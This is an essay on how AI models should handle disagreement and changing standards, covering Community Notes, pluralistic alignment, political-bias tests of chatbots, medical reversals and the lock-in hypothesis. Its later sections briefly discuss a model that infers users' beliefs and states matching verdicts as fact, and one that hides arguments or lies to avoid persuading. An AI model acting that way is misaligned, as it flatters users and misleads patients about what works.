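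On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

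OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error in a proof, and that the company revised fourteen other manuscripts. Hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the manuscripts by then, so the small share withdrawn is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

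Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematical works. The reactions differed partly because the mathematicians were judging different things. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in those that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era for mathematics.

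More Lean code would address Sutherland's worry about errors, but not Bauerschmidt's complaint. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The article points out that mathematicians have decided what is true by consensus for centuries. A proof that Lean accepts but no specialist can follow is correct by Lean's standard but has hardly been examined by the older standard of consensus.

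OpenAI has since used the older standard itself. In late October it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

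## Answers for readers who hold different standards

Because a chatbot writes sentences, it doesn't have to apply a single standard the way an automatic grader that returns one mark does. A developer who doesn't want to impose one camp's verdict on the other could train a chatbot to describe the disagreement, answer from a standpoint the user has chosen, or give different answers in different conversations.

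### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to serve people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
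- Steerable pluralism: someone names a perspective, and the model answers faithfully from it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

For the remedy, the three forms lead to quite different conversations:

| Form | Reply to "Is it verified that the remedy works?" |
|---|---|
| Overton | "People who accept only controlled trials consider it unverified. People who also accept long documented practice consider it verified." |
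| Steerable | "No" to a user who asks it to count only trials, "yes" to a user who asks it to count long practice too |
| Distributional | "No" in six conversations out of ten, "yes" in the other four |

All ten raters could accept the Overton reply as accurate, because it only describes what they think. But a patient who reads it still won't know whether the remedy works. The distributional reply is better suited to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey than to a patient who asks only once.

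Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, and they allow developers to add restrictions, for instance for safety. Because either condition is enough, answer B ("it works") qualifies on popularity alone, and would still qualify after a large trial had found no effect if enough people still believed it. The definition also gives no number for "significant", so a developer who sets the threshold at 5 per cent of the population will list views that a developer who sets it at 30 per cent leaves out. The developer is therefore still choosing a standard when deciding which answers to list.

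Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the range of reasonable answers badly produces false balance, presenting a weak position as if it had as much support as a strong one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but add that language models struggled to do this.

With the distributional form, the developer has to choose a population, and even a perfect match to that population can be misleading. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half of the whole population chooses A, even though its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

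Their survey covers 70 works, of which 29 specify both how the model should handle disagreement and whose judgments it should match. Only four of the 29 study Overton pluralism. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the other two forms, although a chatbot that answers the public probably needs Overton pluralism most.

### Training a model to match a population

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested whether a model can learn the spread of a population's opinions well enough to predict it on new questions. The data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For example, when asked how high a priority the government should give to spending more on education, 53.8 per cent of people chose "a top priority" and 34.0 per cent "important, but not a top priority". Jo trained a very small open model, with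 one billion parameters, on soft labels made from percentages like these.

Before training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Making the untrained model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement may come from lower confidence rather than knowledge of what Americans think. Still, training on one topic, such as politics, nearly always improved the match on others, such as trust in institutions.

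The training also made the model worse on nearly all of the MMLU topics that Jo reports. A second copy, trained on the most common answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but lost much of its ability to write. It stopped jokes before the punchline and left about one in three short stories unfinished. This is a workshop paper about one tiny model, so larger models may well behave differently.

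### Bridging in Community Notes

Bridging means selecting statements that people who usually disagree both accept. The largest working example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short notes to correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The program places each contributor on a spectrum of opinion based on their past ratings (Mohammadi et al., 2026), rather than asking for their politics.

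The program treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Suppose the overall mean is 0.1, all raters have a leniency of 0, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Note | Quality | Viewpoint | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at −1 |
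|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The formula has no lower limit, so a prediction can fall below zero. Raters at +1 like the partisan note slightly more, but only the broad note has support on both sides. If more than 90 per cent of the raters were at +1, the partisan note would have the higher average rating. The program ranks notes by the quality term instead, so a side can't win just by having more raters.

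For this to work, the quality term has to exclude approval that comes from only one side. Many favourable ratings from one side could mean that the note is good or that it suits that side. *Community Notes by X* explains that the program penalises large quality values more heavily than large viewpoint values. The program therefore attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint and counts only the rest as quality.

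According to Indicator, a note needs a score of 0.4 to be published, so the broad note would appear and the partisan one would not. The score changes as more ratings come in, and a published note can later disappear.

The name "quality" overstates what this number measures, which is approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. The formula doesn't take evidence into account. A note also needs approval only from both sides of the division that dominates the ratings, which on X is largely political. Suppose that among both conservatives and liberals, 60% accept only trials as evidence and 40% also accept long practice. A note calling the remedy unproven could then win majorities on both political sides, and so appear to have support across viewpoints, even if everyone who accepts long practice voted against it.

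### How accurate the notes are, and how many never appear

The published notes seem to be fairly accurate, at least in medicine. In 2024 Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that about 97 per cent of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is a good record on a subject that divides Americans politically. The researchers didn't compare these notes with the ones the program held back, so the study doesn't show that bridging made them accurate.

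Most Community Notes on X never reach the public. Volunteers had written over 1.28 million notes by October 2024, but the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* counted only 231,214 helpful ones up to about May 2026. That is fewer than one in five, and the real share must be lower because people kept writing notes between those dates. Many of the rest presumably deserved to fail. Poynter (2024) examined 849 notes on 166 popular posts about the American election, all written on Election Day, and found that only 24 notes had the status "helpful", but only 55 of the posts made a claim that anyone could check.

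The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, looked for useful notes that had not appeared. It found 283 misleading posts about the election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and X wasn't showing the note to all users in 74 per cent of these cases. The group chose the posts itself, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole platform, but the cases do show that an accurate note can fail because one side won't endorse it.

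Delay is another drawback. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful note, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. ISD also describes a "paradox of consensus", in which people may trust the notes partly because notes seldom appear on the most divisive subjects, and trust could fall if they appeared more often.

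Organised groups can also interfere with ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful within about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to mark the note as unhelpful, and a day later the note lost its helpful status.

AI systems' share of helpful notes passed half in May 2026, according to the same tracker. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that human volunteers still rate the notes. If developers train these systems on which notes get displayed, the display rule will work much like a reward model. The systems will learn to write notes that both sides approve of, and these will be true only to the extent that both sides approve of true notes.

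Meta has adopted a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The company says on its *Community Notes* page that it doesn't think it should be one of the "arbiters of truth". Meta doesn't write the notes, but it still decides how much agreement a correction needs when it picks the rule for publishing them.

### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes selects short corrections, while *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) applies a similar idea to a chatbot's whole answer. Stray proposes that on a controversial topic, the model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People approve if they would say the answer fairly includes their perspective. He calls this standard maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point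 of view.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, make the definition exact. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer gets from the two sides. Selection has two steps:

1. Discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other side no less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier.
2. Among those, choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

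If the six raters who accept only trials and the four who accept long practice give 1 to their favourite answer, 0.5 to the next and 0 to the last, the remedy answers score as follows:

| Answer | The six | The four | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, both groups prefer C |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The rule selects C and, like max-min, takes no account of how many people are on each side.

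To test the idea, Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The prompts came from Reddit posts. Some answers were the normal replies of five commercial models. GPT-5.4 wrote the others, either arguing for one side or giving each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on an issue and then said how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

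| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's normal reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1's normal reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These are average positions on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree", so 0.68 doesn't mean 68 per cent approved. Participants gave up surprisingly little by reading both cases instead of only their own, and the two-paragraph answer met the definition of maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues. Equal approval isn't enough on its own. The two sides rated Grok's normal replies almost identically, but on 19 of the 20 issues, one side rated some other answer higher and the other side rated it no lower.

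Some people objected to balance itself. On abortion, the two-paragraph answer lost 26 per cent of conservatives' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider.

The researchers deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that the criterion might also encourage factual accuracy, because each side would penalise the other's falsehoods, but they haven't tested this. It could fail if, for example, the only two answers were a true one that scored 0.9 on one side and 0.2 on the other, and a vague one that scored 0.6 on both. Both would be on the frontier, and the rule would select the vague one.

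### The Habermas Machine

A model can also write a new statement for a particular group instead of choosing an existing answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in rounds:

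1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions.
4. The members read the leading statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The language model drafts revised statements, and the members choose between them.

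In a direct comparison, participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest advantage, but the machine could work with thousands of groups at once, whereas a mediator can work with only one. Participants' views were also somewhat closer together after the process than before it.

The machine compares drafts by majority vote. If the drafts were the three remedy answers, it would pick A, the favourite of six of the ten raters, and the other four would need the criticism round to change the statement. Tessler and colleagues also point out that the machine doesn't check facts. A group that shares a mistaken belief about the remedy would probably get a clear and agreeable statement of that belief.

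### Tests of political balance

Journalists and developers have tried to measure how evenly commercial chatbots treat political questions, and their methods give very different results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a test by the Washington Post of six models, using questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written. The Post told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

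| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's result is striking because its maker markets it as a conservative model. Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

The 30-word limit probably had a large effect, since it left little room for a second argument. Anthropic complained that most people don't use Claude this way, and OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. The scoring is also crude. One question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and Gemini's answer counted as balanced because it was the only one to offer an argument for conquest. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific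 consensus or human rights.

The models differ much less in readers' own judgments. In Stray and colleagues' study, approval was higher on the liberal side than on the conservative side by 0.06 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini. The two studies used different versions of the models, but the comparison suggests that mentioning both sides in 30 words isn't the same as satisfying them in a full answer.

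Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request to defend a Republican policy and a matching one for a Democratic policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally good. The company wants Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It also wants Claude to describe political views so accurately that the people who hold them would agree with the description (Harvey, 2025, in *Anthropic*). In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*.

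In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for its three newest models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI systems, notes that the company's pages didn't give the number of prompt pairs or name the grader. The site ran its own 36 mirror-prompt pairs on two of the models, and other companies' models judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Those results are consistent with true rates from about 82 to 100 per cent, so they neither confirm Anthropic's figure nor cast much doubt on it.

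OpenAI's test, published in 2025 as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to heavily slanted. A model grades the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

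GPT-5.5's 80 per cent in the Post's test may be consistent with such a figure, because most real conversations have nothing to do with politics, and so the share of biased answers is tiny however the model handles the subject. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when someone asks a neutral question, so Grok could do well on Anthropic's pairs and badly on the Post's questions. Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests because they don't include the opinions of people on each side about the answers.

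It isn't settled whether people want balance, either. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher on the study that supplied the Post's questions, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. Stray and colleagues found that people slightly preferred answers on their own side. The results may differ because Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party, and many people disagree with their party on some issues.

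### When both sides approve of something false

Critics of balance have long warned that it gives fringe views undeserved standing. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that they said this about the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The same complaint applies to bridging and maximum equal approval. If people on one side reject a well-supported finding, they will give low ratings to an answer that states it plainly, and both methods will favour a softer answer.

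Approval from both sides can still be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a claim embarrasses conservatives. Liberal raters endorse it 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is true, so their endorsement is no evidence either way. Conservative raters endorse it 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, so an endorsement from one of them triples the odds that it is true. This may partly explain why the published notes on vaccines were so reliable.

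The reasoning works only if raters would like to reject the claim and can tell whether it is accurate. It fails if both sides share a mistake, as they would have about bloodletting when nearly every doctor believed in it, or if people approve of an answer because it is vague. One side's refusal to endorse a claim also isn't enough to show that the claim is false, because they may just dislike it.

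"Community X accepts this" and "this is true" are separate claims that need different evidence. A survey can show that four raters in ten consider a remedy verified, and all ten can agree on that figure, but only evidence about patients can show whether the remedy works. A model can confuse the two claims by reporting a community's belief as a fact, or by reporting a well-established fact as a community's belief. For example, "According to doctors, smoking causes lung cancer" is accurate, but it suggests a doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

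Asked about the remedy, a model could avoid both mistakes by saying, "Controlled trials have not confirmed that it works. Practitioners have recorded many recoveries, but those records don't show how many patients would have recovered without it." This answer gives a reason for trusting the records less, so it isn't neutral. But the four raters can examine that reason and respond to it, perhaps with evidence that patients almost never recover untreated. They couldn't do this with the Overton reply, which only reports who believes what.

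### What adapting the facts would cost

Steering, where the model learns each user's standard and answers by it, seems to be an easier solution. This is harmless when the user openly asks for it. A student who asks how a traditional practitioner would judge a remedy should get the practitioner's view, and will know whose view it is.

The model can mislead users when it infers their standards and states the resulting verdicts as plain fact. Suppose 1,000 patients ask whether the remedy works, and the model tells 600 that it doesn't and 400 that it does. If the remedy is useless, the 400 may put off a treatment that would have helped them, and if it works, the 600 miss out on it. Either way, the developer knew in advance that one group would get a false answer. The model may also guess wrong about what a user believes, since a patient from a community with a strong healing tradition may trust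 only clinical trials.

People would also lose a way to find out that they are mistaken. Stray similarly argues that a chatbot trained never to change anyone's political views would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody. A model that matches its facts to the user has the same defect, because it will never tell someone with a mistaken standard that the standard might be wrong. If two patients compare their contradictory answers, both have reason to stop trusting the model.

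Less personalisation may help even on political questions. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, suggested that a model could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there (Fortune, 2025).

A model can still adapt much of its answer to the reader without changing the facts. It can explain control groups to one patient and not to another, or start with the records if a patient has just asked about them. It can also adapt its advice to what each patient stands to lose. Suppose the evidence makes it 30 per cent likely that the remedy works. A patient with a mild complaint might sensibly try it if it is cheap and safe, while a patient who would have to give up an effective drug probably shouldn't. They can act differently on the same estimate for the same reason that a civil and a criminal jury can return different verdicts on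 the same evidence.

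## Standards that change over time

A developer who has settled on an answer about the remedy still has to decide how long to keep it. Suppose the label is "not verified" in 2026, and people are still using a model trained on it in 2036. The answer could have gone out of date in several ways:

- New evidence: a large trial finds that the remedy works. The standard is the same as before, but the remedy now meets it.
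- A new standard: regulators begin to accept carefully kept records as well as trials. Nobody has learned anything new about the remedy, but the old records now count.
- A change in moral judgment: people come to think it wrong for a doctor to give an unproven remedy merely as a comfort, which most of them used to accept.

### Documented cases

New evidence has overturned many accepted answers in medicine. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted "medical reversals", practices that randomized trials found to be no better than an older or lesser form of care. They searched issues published between 2003 and 2017 and found 3,017 trials, of which 1,644 tested a practice already in use. In 415 of these, the practice did no better. They dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which pool the evidence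 on a question, contradicted the trial, leaving 396 reversals.

National guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5 per cent of patients with the stockings and 1 per cent of those without.

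The 396 reversals are 24 per cent of the trials of established practices, but that figure may overstate how much of established medicine is useless. Researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, and editors of leading journals like surprising results. The share was lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 per cent. Some of the 396 reversals are also less clear than the one on stockings. In a trial of breast screening for women in their forties, deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower with screening, but the uncertainty ranged from a 34 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase, so the trial neither confirmed a benefit nor ruled one out.

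The standard of proof in mathematics has changed. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them, which took more than 1,000 hours. No person could repeat the check by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof, because part of the case for it now came from something like an experiment.

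Thomas Hales met similar doubts in 1998, when he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 per cent of space. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005, and in 2014 Hales's team finished a version in which software had checked every logical step. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem. Within forty years, relying on a computer had gone from a reason to doubt a proof to the strictest way to check one. The four-colour theorem was true all along, but an answer key from 1977 that listed it as "unproved" would have been correct by the standard of many mathematicians at the time.

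Moral judgments can change just as much. In Gallup polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. Some of the earlier opposition depended on false claims about biology, so evidence probably played a part in the change, but many opponents simply thought such marriages wrong. A developer who had hired ten typical American raters in 1958 would have got a near-unanimous gold label disapproving of these marriages.

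Individuals change their minds too, and a developer may find it hard to tell why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's judgments change, the ones a model should follow depend on whether she changed her answer arbitrarily or adopted new values. Preference comparisons record her choices but not her reasons.

### Whether past mistakes discredit present standards

One argument is that nobody should trust today's standards much. The doctors who recommended stockings and the Americans who opposed interracial marriage were presumably confident too, so people's confidence today doesn't show that their standards are better. Philosophers of science call a similar argument the pessimistic induction. It holds that many successful theories turned out to be false, so current ones probably will too.

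But many revisions served the aims of the people who held the older standard. Doctors prescribed stockings to prevent clots, and the trial measured clots, so they could accept the result without changing what they cared about. They also already considered randomized trials good evidence. When a procedure catches mistakes like this, people have reason to trust it more and to be less confident in claims it hasn't tested.

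The reversal study gives this reply some support. Systematic reviews reached a clear conclusion on 228 of the 415 apparent reversals and agreed with the trial in 209 of those 228, or 92 per cent. That figure probably overstates how reliable the trials are, since a review may include the same trial it confirms.

For proofs, the reply works when the aim is to rule out errors, which software does better than a panel that is 99 per cent certain. But mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and a computer check of a thousand cases gives them little help with that.

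The reply is weakest for morality. An American in 1958 who believed that all people are equal had a reason of her own to change her mind about interracial marriage, but a neighbour who thought that the races should live apart did not, and would have seen the later change as decline. The pessimistic argument, however, also relies on a present moral judgment, that opposing interracial marriage in 1958 was a mistake, so it can't justify doubting all present judgments equally. The example does give reason to expect some errors, particularly where nobody has tested a claim or where the people it harms have had little chance to object.

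### How old answers stay in a model

Pretraining text often has no reliable date, so a model can learn from an outdated textbook just as it learns from the replacement. Models trained only on old text show what it contains. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. When researchers gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. One repeated an antisemitic stereotype of the period, and the other invented population figures that contradicted each other. The phrase was leading, and a neutral opening produced a birth notice, so these samples show only that a prompt can bring out the prejudice. A general-purpose model may learn from similar columns, mixed with far more recent writing.

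Answer keys can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a key to 1,000 medical questions is entirely correct when written, and new evidence overturns 3 per cent of the remaining correct answers each year. After one year 970 answers are still right. After ten years about 737 are (1,000 × 0.97¹⁰), so 26 per cent of the key is wrong, and after 23 years more than half of it is. The 3 per cent is invented because the reversal studies, which count trials and don't follow a fixed set of practices over time, can't supply a real rate.

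A model that knew the current answer to every question would score 74 per cent on the ten-year-old answer key, while a model that had memorized the key would score 100 per cent. If a developer used the key to grade answers during training, the first model would learn to give the key's outdated answers.

Developers also use existing models to label data for new ones. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking machine-suggested labels. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work, and when there are millions of items, they can check only a sample. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, adds that people sometimes treat machine-made labels as reliable largely because a big technology company produced them.

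Suppose a trial confirms the remedy in 2030, but a developer uses the 2026 model to label training data for a 2031 model. The new model will also learn "not verified", from data that appear five years newer than they are. Machine-made data are safer when somebody can test the result against real-world data. In one of Offenhuber's examples, researchers train a model on artificial brain scans and can then measure how well it recognises real tumours.

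### The lock-in hypothesis

People also learn from models, so developers can collect a model's old answer as if it were a fresh human opinion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this feedback loop could make a whole population settle permanently on a false belief.

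In one mathematical model, an AI and its users try to estimate a quantity. At each step, every user combines a noisy measurement with the AI's estimate, which is based on the users' opinions. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice. The AI then learns from their updated opinions, and the double counting continues.

Suppose a group has N members, one AI and N − 1 users. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. Each time opinions pass from the users to the AI and back, the weight of old opinions is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old opinions grows exponentially while new measurements add up only steadily, so the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate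 distorted by its early errors. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

The weights probably shrink as the number of users grows, so that threshold is harder to cross than it looks. If the AI only averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ above 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. They also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking.

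They then simulated the process with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent started with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model summarising all the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. The researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so some convergence was to be expected. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it could be a quirk of the language model that people don't share.

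Data from real users gave mixed results. The researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three switches to newer versions that the researchers could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

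Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why variety dropped. The drop also falls short of confirming their hypothesis, because people can raise fewer topics without agreeing more about them, and greater agreement doesn't mean they are wrong.

Contact with AI doesn't always reduce variety. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes research in which groups of AI systems became more alike over successive rounds, while groups that mixed people with AI stayed varied the longest. The mixed groups were creating things together, so the result may not apply to beliefs about medicine.

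### Four policies

A developer who knows that standards change could respond in different ways:

| Policy | What the developer would record about the remedy |
|---|---|
| Use today's best standard | "Not verified" |
| Date the label and its standard | "Not verified by controlled trials, as of October 2026" |
| Defer to agreement after reflection | The verdict that people would reach if they were well informed and had thought about it long enough |
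| Make revision easy | "Not verified", with a date for the next review and a way to challenge the label |

Training a model to today's best standard gives patients the most reliable answer available. But the model learns untested verdicts in the same form as well-tested ones, and if it repeats an untested verdict to millions of people, researchers may be less likely to question it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how norms develop when people use AI frequently, and they warn of lock-in when developers align a model to values that then stay fixed. Their warning comes from equations and simulations, so it depends on the assumptions they chose.

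Dating each label would help a later developer find every label that relied on an abandoned standard, and would help a model explain what doctors recommended in 2005. But developers would still have to decide which standard the model should use when a patient asks whether a remedy works.

Old text is also hard to date and interpret. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to filter text extensively to keep later material out of the training set. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a test of how well models represent the past. It notes that students who ask a model to speak for an earlier period have had no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

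An exaggerated picture of the past could still change what people believe about it. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people play a game in which they guessed a model's verdicts on questions such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her. Half played with a model trained on text from before 1930, and half with GPT-5.5. Before and after the game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who played with the old model, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who played with GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed, because the surviving text is a partial record. They took the second ratings immediately after the game, so the effect may not have lasted.

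Training a model to meet the standards people would agree on after reflection would avoid tying it to the opinions of one period. In reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about particular cases, and her judgments to fit her principles, until the two agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004 as a goal for a future superintelligent AI, extends the idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. On this view, the majority who opposed interracial marriage in 1958 don't settle the question, since they might have judged differently after more thought.

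Nobody can observe such an agreement, however, so the developer has to guess what people would conclude, and she will probably guess that they would come to agree with her. People who start from different judgments might also reach different equilibria. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. Leibo and colleagues fear that pursuing one ideal could become coercive by discrediting views that don't fit it. They accept, though, that careful versions of the proposal treat uncertainty about the result as a reason for caution. The policy adds little in the case of the remedy, because well-informed people would presumably ask for a better trial.

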